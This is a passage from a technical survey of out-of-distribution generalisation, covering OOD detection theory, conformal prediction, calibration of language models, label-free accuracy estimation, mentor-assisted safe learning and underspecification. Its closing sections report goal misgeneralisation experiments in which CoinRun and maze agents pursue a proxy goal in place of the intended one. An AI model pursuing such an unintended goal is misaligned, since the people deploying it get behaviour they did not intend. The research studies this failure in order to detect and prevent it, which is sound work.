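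Length generalisation can succeed if the architecture contains the step that has to be repeated. Xu and colleagues explain in this way why some graph neural networks find shortest paths in graphs much larger than those they trained on. A classical algorithm for the problem repeats the update

$$d_k(u) = \min_v \big[\,d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\,\big],$$

where $d_k(u)$ is the length of the shortest route to node $u$ in at most $k$ steps and $w(v,u)$ is the length of the link from $v$ to $u$. A graph network also updates each node from its neighbours. If it combines the neighbours by taking a minimum, its learned part only has to add two numbers. Addition is linear, and ReLU networks extrapolate linear functions. If the network combines neighbours by summing, the learned part has to imitate the minimum as well, which it can do within the training range but not beyond it.

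Xu and colleagues proved this for a simplified case and supported it with experiments on shortest paths, the largest number of links at any node, and the motion of bodies under gravity. With a suitable architecture and varied training data, the networks predicted well on graphs with sizes and link lengths not seen in training. But a designer who does not know the algorithm cannot know to build in the minimum operation, and the same network with the wrong operation might fit the small graphs just as well.

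### New tasks within a prompt

A language model can sometimes perform a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. The test tasks, as well as the inputs, may then differ from those in training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* studies this shift in tasks for linear regression, where each task is a vector $w$, the prompt contains pairs of $x$ and $w \cdot x$, and the model must predict the value for a new $x$. The pretraining tasks come from low-dimensional subspaces, and the shift is the angle between those subspaces and the subspace of the test tasks.

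A single layer of linear attention, a simplified transformer, generalizes differently depending on how varied its pretraining tasks were. If they came from a union of several subspaces, the model can handle tasks at every angle, including tasks that had probability zero in pretraining, but if they came from a single Gaussian distribution, its error depends on the angle.

In the plane, a model trained only on tasks along the horizontal axis may learn to detect only the horizontal component. Given a task at angle $\theta$ to that axis, it would recover the part $\cos\theta$ and miss the part $\sin\theta$. Its squared error would then be proportional to $\sin^2\theta$, reaching half its maximum at 45°. A model trained on tasks along both axes can recover both components and add them, even if it never saw a diagonal task. The experiments found the same pattern in GPT-2, an early language model.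 The positive result holds only if the new tasks combine directions that pretraining covered and the target stays linear.

### What each guarantee assumes

All these guarantees rest on an assumption about the target outside the data, such as the sparsity theorem's assumption that the true rule uses few features. Training data can sometimes refute such an assumption, as records of large central flats at \$1,440 would refute the additive model, but they can never confirm it for the cases that are missing. A ReLU network trained on $y = x$ up to $x=3$ will continue the line, but the data are equally consistent with a quantity that stops growing at 10. Similarly, adding $10^{-9}/(1.2-x)$ to a target that is holomorphic up to $\pm 1.25$ changes it by at most $5 \times 10^{-9}$ on $[-1,1]$ but makes it infinite at $x = 1.2$.

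The reasons for accepting an assumption therefore have to come from outside the training data. An engineer who knows that $x$ is the angle of a rotating shaft has a good reason to give the network $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs, because the shaft is in the same position after a full turn. If $x$ is the time since a machine was switched on, that reason does not apply, even if the training curve is the same.

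## Methods and theorems for knowing when a prediction can be trusted

Even when no one can justify an assumption about the whole target function, a developer may still want to know which of a model's predictions to act on. This involves at least three questions, which people often treat as one: whether an input is unfamiliar, whether the prediction for it is likely to be wrong, and how accurate the model will be on a new population. Answering one may not answer the others. A photograph with a yellow corner pixel is unfamiliar, yet rule A labels it correctly. A blurred picture of a dog may be typical of the training data and still get the wrong label. Someone may also know that a model errs on 11% of a population without knowing which predictions are wrong.

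### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An OOD detector decides whether an input came from the training distribution. Many detectors reuse the classifier's own outputs $f_1,\dots,f_K$, one for each class. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, and the detector flags the input if the largest of them,

$$\max_k \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_c e^{f_c}},$$

falls below a threshold. This quantity is the maximum softmax probability. An alternative is the energy score, $\log\sum_c e^{f_c}$, which also reflects the overall size of the outputs. Outputs of $(2,1,0)$ and $(12,11,10)$ both have a maximum softmax probability of 0.67, but their energy scores are 2.4 and 12.4.

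Unusual inputs can lower or raise these scores. If a network's predictions drift towards the class frequencies, as Kang and colleagues observed, the maximum softmax probability falls. But if a ReLU network's outputs grow linearly as inputs move away from the training data, the gap between the two largest outputs normally grows too, and the maximum softmax probability approaches 1.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm can learn to detect inputs from outside its training distribution. Their classifier has $K$ known classes and one extra answer, "none of these", but its training examples all come from the known classes. Detection is learnable if, as training examples accumulate, some algorithm's expected loss approaches the lowest possible within the hypothesis class. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar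 and unfamiliar distributions in a specified family, whatever share $\alpha$ of the test inputs is unfamiliar.

Overlap between the two distributions makes this impossible in many cases. Suppose that 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones look exactly alike. A rule that accepts these inputs has an error rate of $0.5\alpha$, and a rule that rejects them has an error rate of $0.1(1-\alpha)$. Accepting is better if $\alpha$ is below 1/6 and worse if it is above, but the training data contain no information about $\alpha$. Fang and colleagues express the difficulty as a condition on the lowest achievable losses:

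$$\inf_h R^\alpha(h) \;=\; (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are the losses on familiar and unfamiliar inputs and $R^\alpha$ is their weighted average. In the example the right-hand side is zero, because a rule that accepts everything makes no mistakes on familiar inputs and a rule that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar ones. The left-hand side is positive, since no single rule does both. For one fixed pair of distributions, detection is learnable exactly when this equation holds for every $\alpha$.

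Detection can also be unlearnable when the supports are separate. A class of finite VC dimension cannot draw every boundary. For example, rules that accept everything up to some value $t$ cannot accept the middle of a line and reject both ends. Fang and colleagues prove that a class of finite VC dimension cannot learn detection for all pairs of separate supports if it can reject any given input and sets no limit on how many inputs a rule accepts. For fully connected networks, detection across all such pairs is learnable, with a large enough network, if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, since a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $256^{3072}$ possible values. But with a single known class, the hypothesis class must then contain almost every way of dividing the inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, and a learner that can draw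 any boundary has no basis for accepting an image it has not seen.

The positive results hold for restricted families of distributions. If the family contains finitely many familiar distributions on a bounded set of inputs, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, one rule comes arbitrarily close to the best possible performance on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution in the family. For a more concrete case, suppose unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a distance $\tau$ from the familiar ones. A detector that accepts an input only if some training example lies within $\tau$ of it will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will accept nearly all familiar ones once the sample is large enough. Handwritten digits and colour photographs may be separated by such a gap. Telling the ten classes of CIFAR-10 from the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, a similar collection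 of small photographs, is much harder because the two may overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave open when such detection is feasible.

An input's unfamiliarity is a poor guide to whether a model will get it wrong. The classifier in the brightness example still labeled most images correctly after a noticeable change, and in the video game CoinRun, elaborate detectors failed to flag the levels where an agent pursued the wrong goal.

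### Intervals that cover the right answer

Vladimir Vovk and others developed conformal prediction, which attaches an interval to each prediction of any model, good or bad. Suppose a model predicts monthly rents, and its absolute errors on nine held-out flats are 10, 20, 30, 45, 60, 70, 90, 120 and 200 dollars. The model predicts \$1,000 for a tenth flat. The eighth-smallest error is \$120, so the 80% interval runs from \$880 to \$1,120.

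The argument assumes only that the ten flats are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The tenth flat's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. It is at most \$120 exactly when its rank is 8 or lower, which has probability 8/10. In general, with $n$ held-out errors and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, one uses the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest error. A 95% interval would require the tenth-smallest of nine errors, which does not exist, so the interval has to be infinitely wide.

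The 80% coverage is an average over all flats. If a fifth of the flats are in the centre, the intervals could miss every central flat and cover all the others. Coverage could then fall far below 80% if the share of central flats grew, so conformal prediction is still vulnerable to distribution shift.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) adapts the method to shifts with known weights, weighting each error by the ratio of new to old frequency for that kind of case. Suppose central flats make up a quarter of the old market and half of the new one. The ratio is then three times as high for a central flat as for an outlying one, so central flats can be given a weight of 3 and outlying ones a weight of 1. Suppose also that the errors of 120 and 200 come from central flats, the other seven errors come from outlying ones, and the new flat is central. The total weight,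 including the new flat's, is $7 + 2\times 3 + 3 = 16$, and the interval must cover errors with at least 80% of it, or 12.8. The errors up to 120 have a weight of only 10, while those up to 200 have 13, so the interval widens to \$800–\$1,200. If the old market had contained no central flats, the new flat's weight would be infinite and so would its interval. An infinite interval correctly reflects the lack of data on central flats, but obtaining it requires knowing the weights and assuming that the relation between flats and rents has not changed.

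Another repair deals with drift over time. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès adjust the nominal miss rate after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_{t+1}$ and so widens the next interval. After $T$ cases, the share of misses differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$. With $\alpha_1 = \alpha = 0.2$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and 1,000 flats, that is 1.7 percentage points. This holds for any sequence of cases whatever, with no exchangeability at all. In return, the developer has to learn the true rent soon after each prediction. The promise is also weak, because a method that gave an infinite interval to four flats in five and an empty one to the fifth would satisfy it.

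### Calibration and ensembles under shift

A classifier usually outputs a probability instead of an interval. If its probabilities are calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and someone who acts only on answers with confidence above $1-\varepsilon$ will be wrong at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time.

Calibration depends on the data distribution as well as the model. The classifier of day and night photographs in the section on comparing distributions was wrong on 2.18% of training images and 11% of test images. If it reported 97.82% confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated on the training images and nearly nine points overconfident on the test images, even though no image's label had changed.

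*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) is the classic comparison of uncertainty estimates under shift, using images, text and advertising data. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the shift grew. Temperature scaling, a common remedy that divides all the outputs by a constant chosen on held-out training data, worked well on the training distribution but poorly under shift. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks that started from different random settings, performed best in most tests, and about five networks were often enough.

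Later results qualify both findings. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that newer image models, especially those without convolutions, were better calibrated and lost less calibration under shift. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe et al., 2022) found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's advantages, and that ensembles did no better under shift than their accuracy on the training distribution would predict. An ensemble also cannot reveal a mistake that all its members share. If every network learns rule B, they will all give the same wrong answer on every yellow-pixel photograph.

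The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy depends on the kind of shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, compared an image classifier's average confidence, after temperature scaling, with its true accuracy. On new versions of ImageNet whose pictures were collected differently, the gap averaged 6 points. When the test pictures showed kinds of object missing from training, such as new kinds of bear in the class "bear", the gap was 22 to 30 points.

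### Language models before and after post-training

A base language model is trained only to predict the next token of text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Claims that language models "know what they don't know" are mostly about base models.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured how confident language models were in the meaning of their answers. They sampled many answers to each question and had another model group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. On four datasets, base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration became unreliable after instruction tuning, or when the model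 reasoned step by step before answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration through the training loss. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce its average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided that the model can tell how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing, which it usually can't do if it still has to reason its way to an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this type remain. They conjecture that pretraining finds them all, and support this with weaker theorems and their experiments. The conjecture covers questions that resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. For questions unlike any in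 that text, an error in confidence would barely have affected the training loss, so the explanation gives no reason to expect calibration.

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested fifteen post-trained models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using 642,210 prompts. It took the probability of the answer letter as the model's confidence. Most models had confidence above 95% even on groups of questions where they were right only 60% of the time. More accurate models were no better calibrated (the correlation was −0.07).

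The confidences were still informative. Plaut and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for a useless score. In an earlier version of the paper, this figure was 52% for Falcon 7B, which answered 29% of questions correctly, and 86% for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87% correctly. The figure is strongly related to accuracy across models, but there are exceptions, such as Mixtral 8x7B, which answered 69% of questions correctly but scored only 62%.

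A ranking is enough for deciding when to abstain. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and an abstention scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% for $c=1$ and 67% for $c=2$. An overconfident model's stated probability cannot be compared directly with these figures, but twenty labelled questions were enough to find a threshold that substantially improved the scores. The twenty were a random sample of the same questions, so the result does not show that the threshold would work for other kinds of question. All fifteen models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study left out reasoning models because OpenAI's interface did not supply their probabilities.

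### Estimating accuracy without labels

Someone deciding whether to use a model in a new hospital may care more about its overall accuracy there than about single predictions. Labelled cases from that hospital could be used to estimate this accuracy, but they are often expensive. Garg and colleagues proved that labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs are enough to identify the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift determine the whole relation between inputs and labels in the test distribution. Estimating accuracy from such data is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

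A medical test shows why. In the training population half the people are ill, and the test is positive for 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. The model calls everyone with a positive result ill and is wrong 15% of the time. In the new population only 17% of results are positive. There are two natural explanations:

- Under covariate shift, a positive or negative result means what it meant before. The model is wrong about 11.1% of people with positive results and 18.2% of those with negative ones, so its error rate is now 17%.
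- Under label shift, the frequency of the illness has changed but the test behaves as before among ill and healthy people. Then 10% of the new population must be ill, and the error rate is 11%.

The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so no method of estimation can be right in both.

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), proposed by Garg and colleagues, estimates a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. It assumes that the share of cases below a fixed confidence threshold equals the error rate both before and after the shift, though individual cases below the threshold need not be wrong. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of held-out training images. ATC sets the threshold so that 10% of these images have lower confidence, say at 0.7. If 25% of the new images fall below 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

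The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for three methods after temperature scaling. The second method trains two networks and takes their disagreement rate as an estimate of the error rate.

| Test images | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New versions of ImageNet | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 with blur, noise and similar damage | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
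| Satellite images in FMoW-WILDS | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Animals of the same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals of new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects of new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC is clearly the best of the three. Its errors on the first four rows are small enough for the estimates to be useful, but an error of 18 points is too large. It does worst when new subpopulations appear, and a developer cannot tell from unlabelled images alone which row of the table applies. In a simple model with one reliable feature and one spurious one, Garg and colleagues found that ATC estimates accuracy correctly however much the spurious correlation changes, but overestimates it if the reliable feature's range shrinks towards the boundary between the classes. In the red-pixel example, a network that follows rule B can be as confident about yellow-pixel images as about red-pixel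 ones. ATC would then estimate the same high accuracy as in training, although the true accuracy is zero.

### Forecasting the error in a new domain

A researcher with data from many settings can fit a model in one, test it in another, and use the errors to estimate how well it will predict in a new setting. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses such errors to construct intervals like those of conformal prediction, but with whole datasets as the units instead of single cases. The method assumes that the settings are exchangeable, which allows large differences between them as long as nobody could have predicted which way the new one would differ.

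They collected 44 domains from 14 papers in experimental economics. In each domain, a group of people stated the sure amount of money they considered as good as a given lottery. The researchers fitted a model to one domain, measured its error on another, and repeated this for all $44 \times 43 = 1{,}892$ ordered pairs. The forecast interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these errors.

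With an unseen 45th domain there would be $45 \times 44 = 1{,}980$ pairs, and under exchangeability the next transfer is equally likely to be any of them. The interval is certain to contain 90% of the 1,892 observed errors, so it covers the next one with probability at least $0.9 \times 1{,}892/1{,}980$, or 86%. More generally, for models fitted to $r$ of $n$ domains and an interval between the $1-\tau$ and $\tau$ quantiles, the coverage is at least

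$$(2\tau-1)\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}.$$

Andrews and colleagues used the intervals to compare two economic models with two general-purpose learning algorithms. The economic models were expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to misjudge probabilities. The algorithms were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression. When training and test data came from the same domain, both algorithms beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 domains, but the margin was small. The error of prospect theory was on average 1.06 times that of the forest. When the training and test data came from different domains, the economic models did better. The intervals overlapped, but the upper ends for the algorithms were about twice as high as those for the economic models.

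Two further tests count against the obvious explanation that the algorithms overfitted to the quirks of one group of people. Thirty of the domains came from a single study that gave almost the same 28 lotteries to people in thirty countries. Across these countries, the algorithms and the economic models had indistinguishable intervals for transfer error. When the researchers instead treated each lottery as a domain, so that models had to predict for lotteries they had never seen, the economic models' advantage was larger than in the main comparison. The algorithms therefore did badly when the inputs changed, but about as well as the economic models when only the people changed.

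In a simplified example adapted from the paper, someone values an even chance of \$10 or nothing at \$3. An expected-utility model and a decision tree can both fit this one example. The two models are then tested on a lottery that pays \$20 with probability 10% and \$10 otherwise, which people value at \$11. The fitted utility model predicts \$10.87. The tree predicts \$3 because that was the only value in its training data.

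The result depends on the collection of domains, and 30 of the 44 come from one study. When the researchers counted each of the 14 papers as one domain, the economic models still transferred better, but their advantage shrank with three training domains instead of one. The exchangeability assumption is a more serious concern, since experimenters may choose sites where they expect large effects. Andrews and colleagues extend the intervals to cases where a new domain may be up to $\Gamma$ times more or less probable than under the old process. The factor $(n-r)/(n+1)$ becomes $(n-r)/(n+\Gamma^2)$, and the interval widens. For $\Gamma = 2$, the guaranteed coverage in the example falls from 86% to 81%. Prospect theory's worst-case upper limit was no higher than the random forest's for any $\Gamma$, which suggests that the ranking is more robust to violations of exchangeability than the forecasts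 are.

### Guarantees for models that may abstain

In some settings, a guarantee is possible only if the model may decline to answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner with labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs from any distribution, even one chosen by an adversary.

1. Choose a function $h$ in the hypothesis class that fits the training examples.
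2. Look for another function $c$ in the class that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, and return to step 2. If there is none, stop.

Each round rejects more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. At the end, no function that fits the training data disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining test inputs. The true rule fits the training data, so $h$ is wrong on at most that share without abstaining. The algorithm also rarely rejects new inputs from the training distribution, because every $c$ agreed with $h$ on the training sample and the VC argument extends this to fresh draws. For a class of VC dimension $d$, with $n$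 training examples and $n$ test inputs, both the error rate and the rate of rejecting such new inputs are of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

In the red-pixel example, $h$ may be rule A and $c$ rule B, in which case the algorithm rejects every yellow-pixel image. This is correct, but it leaves the user with no answers for those images. The guarantee does not limit how many test inputs the algorithm rejects when the training and test distributions are very different. For almost any input outside the training data, a class as rich as a large neural network contains a function that fits the training data and disagrees with $h$ on that input. The theorem also assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and stays the same, and that the test inputs are available in advance. Searching for $c$ is computationally intractable for many classes.

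Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) reduce the computation in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* by making one decision about the whole test set. Their algorithm either returns a classifier with a guarantee of low test error or returns none. It must return one with high probability whenever the test and training inputs have the same distribution, which rules out an algorithm that never returns a classifier. One of their tests compares averages, variances and other simple moments of the test inputs with those of the training distribution. If these match, then for certain classes two functions that agree in training cannot disagree much on the test set. The efficient algorithms cover classes such as linear threshold rules and decision trees, and assume that the training inputs follow a known, convenient distribution such as a Gaussian. They also need the joint error $\lambda$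 of the earlier bounds to be small, which cannot be confirmed from unlabelled data.

### Asking a mentor for help

In the theorems above, a mistake is equally bad whenever it happens. But an agent that acts repeatedly may make a mistake from which it cannot recover. A 0.1% risk of catastrophe per decision leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 decisions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) therefore studies the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. The agent may ask a mentor what to do, and aims to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

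They first prove that this is impossible in general. Any algorithm either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting where mistakes are recoverable. And what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action there, then for some constant $L$

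$$\big|\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The algorithm learns a policy from the mentor's answers. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has taken the proposed action in a situation close to the current one. If not, it queries the mentor. As the number of decisions grows, both the query rate and the shortfall from the mentor's performance approach zero.

The proof relies on an OOD detector, which is adequate only under the second assumption, about how distance is measured. Two surgical patients may be close in age and blood pressure, but if only one still takes aspirin, an action that was safe for one may be dangerous for the other. If the distance measure leaves out aspirin, this difference will never lead the agent to ask the mentor for help. The mentor also has to be available and competent, since the guarantee is only relative to the mentor's record.

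Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent without a mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn*. The agent can always choose a safe action that earns nothing, and it learns for which inputs other actions are worth the risk. They assume, among other things, that the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

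## Controlled experiments on what trained networks carry over to new conditions

The theorems in the preceding sections depend on how test cases relate to training cases, which a developer usually does not know. An experimenter can control this relationship by building the training data herself. Usually, she chooses data that two or more rules fit equally well, trains a network, and then changes one feature so that the rules give different answers. With the red-pixel photographs, she would turn the pixel yellow and count how many of the network's answers change. If the answers do not change for a second network, trained on images with corner pixels of various colours, then the pixel's constant colour in the training data caused the first network's failure.

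An experiment like this can show that a failure is possible and what causes it, but not how often large models fail this way on natural data, because the experimenter deliberately built the ambiguity into the data. Similarly, a success shows only that the model can handle the change the experimenter tested.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

Ordinary training sometimes produces competing rules by chance, without anyone constructing them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. To detect this, they trained the same network repeatedly, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed, which sets details such as the initial weights. They checked that the models scored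 about the same on the ordinary test set, then compared them on stress tests, which use data chosen to probe one particular property.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, an infected person passes on the disease at a rate of $\beta$ per day and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. If it is 0.2 per day, $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ fits the early data as well as $\beta = 0.25$ with $D = 20$, but about 4.5% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values and 48% with the second. When the researchers fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$.

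Their main image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, trained on ImageNet with different random seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much larger set of images. The table gives each group's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
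| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the copies of ResNet-50 varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on unaltered ones. If their accuracies are roughly normally distributed, about one copy in twenty scores below 15% or above 24.5%. A developer could not have picked out the better copies beforehand, because accuracy on ImageNet had no clear correlation with accuracy on the altered images. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but a typical pair disagreed on 51% of its images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes. Some of that increase is expected, because models that are wrong more often have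 more ways to differ.

The seed explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy, however. Every copy of ResNet-50 fell from about 76% to about 20% on pixelated images, and changing the seed moved the result by only a few points. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a shortcut feature helps in training, so every well-trained model uses it. The shared drop could also come from an inductive bias common to all copies of the architecture. Changing the seed would not reveal such a bias, and they describe their method as a conservative test.

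They found similar effects in applied models. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a new type of camera than on the ordinary test set. Two of them had almost the same calibration on four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. There were only 287 images from the new camera, but sampling error did not easily explain the larger spread (one-sided $p = 0.007$). They also built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from genetic variants, choosing different representatives from groups of nearly interchangeable variants. The models' ranking on British people was only weakly correlated with their ranking on other people (rank correlation 0.135).

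D'Amour and colleagues also found variation among language models. They trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models had similar test scores, but they relied on gender to very different degrees when comparing sentences about a man or a woman with sentences about, say, a doctor. The correlation between their judgements and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

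### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent chooses actions and learns from the rewards that follow. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the researchers put the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

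They call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent that gets stuck or dies in a new level has lost its capabilities, while this one keeps its capabilities and appears to use them for a different goal. They make "appears to" precise by comparing two explanations of a recorded sequence of actions $\tau$:

$$\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \;>\; \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

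The left-hand side is the probability of $\tau$ if it came from an agent pursuing some reward $R$, and the right-hand side is its probability if it came from an arbitrary fixed policy $d$. The $\eta$ terms are prior weights. If the inequality holds on average while the agent earns little reward, the agent has misgeneralised. Whether this condition is met depends on the priors, and Langosco and colleagues computed these sums only for a small grid world. For CoinRun they relied on there being a plausible alternative goal, and further tests favoured "move right" over "move to the wall".

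In the control condition, randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. This makes it fairly clear that the agents failed because the original levels, though varied in layout, enemies and obstacles, always had the coin at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also succeeded with coins in the rest of it.

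That result does not hold in every game. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear. Agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. In a similar maze, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested methods that choose the agent's training levels instead of drawing them at random from a fixed mixture. These methods trained the agent more often on the rare levels where the cheese was away from the corner, which in some cases reduced the failure.

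Success rates in CoinRun need a baseline because agents often run into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) tested a player that only ran and jumped to the right at random, which collected 55.5% of the moved coins. The standard trained agent did 3.6 percentage points better. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it. The claim that trained agents ignore the coin is therefore close to the truth but slightly too strong.

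### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent could detect that the coin had moved. The agent could hand over single decisions to an expert that had trained on the moved coins. To determine when it should ask for help, they tried five measures of uncertainty in its choice of action, as well as Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector, on both the raw image and the agent's internal representation of it. Every method did better than no help, but none did better than asking at random with a fixed probability at every step. With the uncertainty measures, the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the coin.

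Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies for deciding when to ask, using the test levels themselves, to see how much better an agent could do. The policy that received the image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's internal representation asked more often without the coin (13.4% of steps) than with it (6.1%), mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's representation leaves out the coin. The evidence is indirect, since asking near ledges was a good strategy anyway. Training a classifier to read the coin's position from the representation would test this directly.

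Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and others in which the expert took control for the rest of the level after the agent's first request for help. Two simple methods did best. One asks for help when the probability of the agent's preferred action falls below a threshold, and the other asks with a fixed probability at each step. Deep SVDD and an ensemble did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

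With a fixed 0.5% chance of asking for help at each step, the agent has a 39% chance of having asked after 100 steps and a 92% chance after 500. It seldom asks in levels it finishes quickly, but usually asks if it has missed the coin and is waiting at the wall. Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal were dangerous, asking after reaching it would be too late. He suggests that the detectors failed because moving a small yellow coin is a much subtler shift than those in most research on OOD detection.

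### Predicting the goal from the training history

CoinRun shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but not which goal a developer should expect. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, preferring the matching colour to the matching shape.

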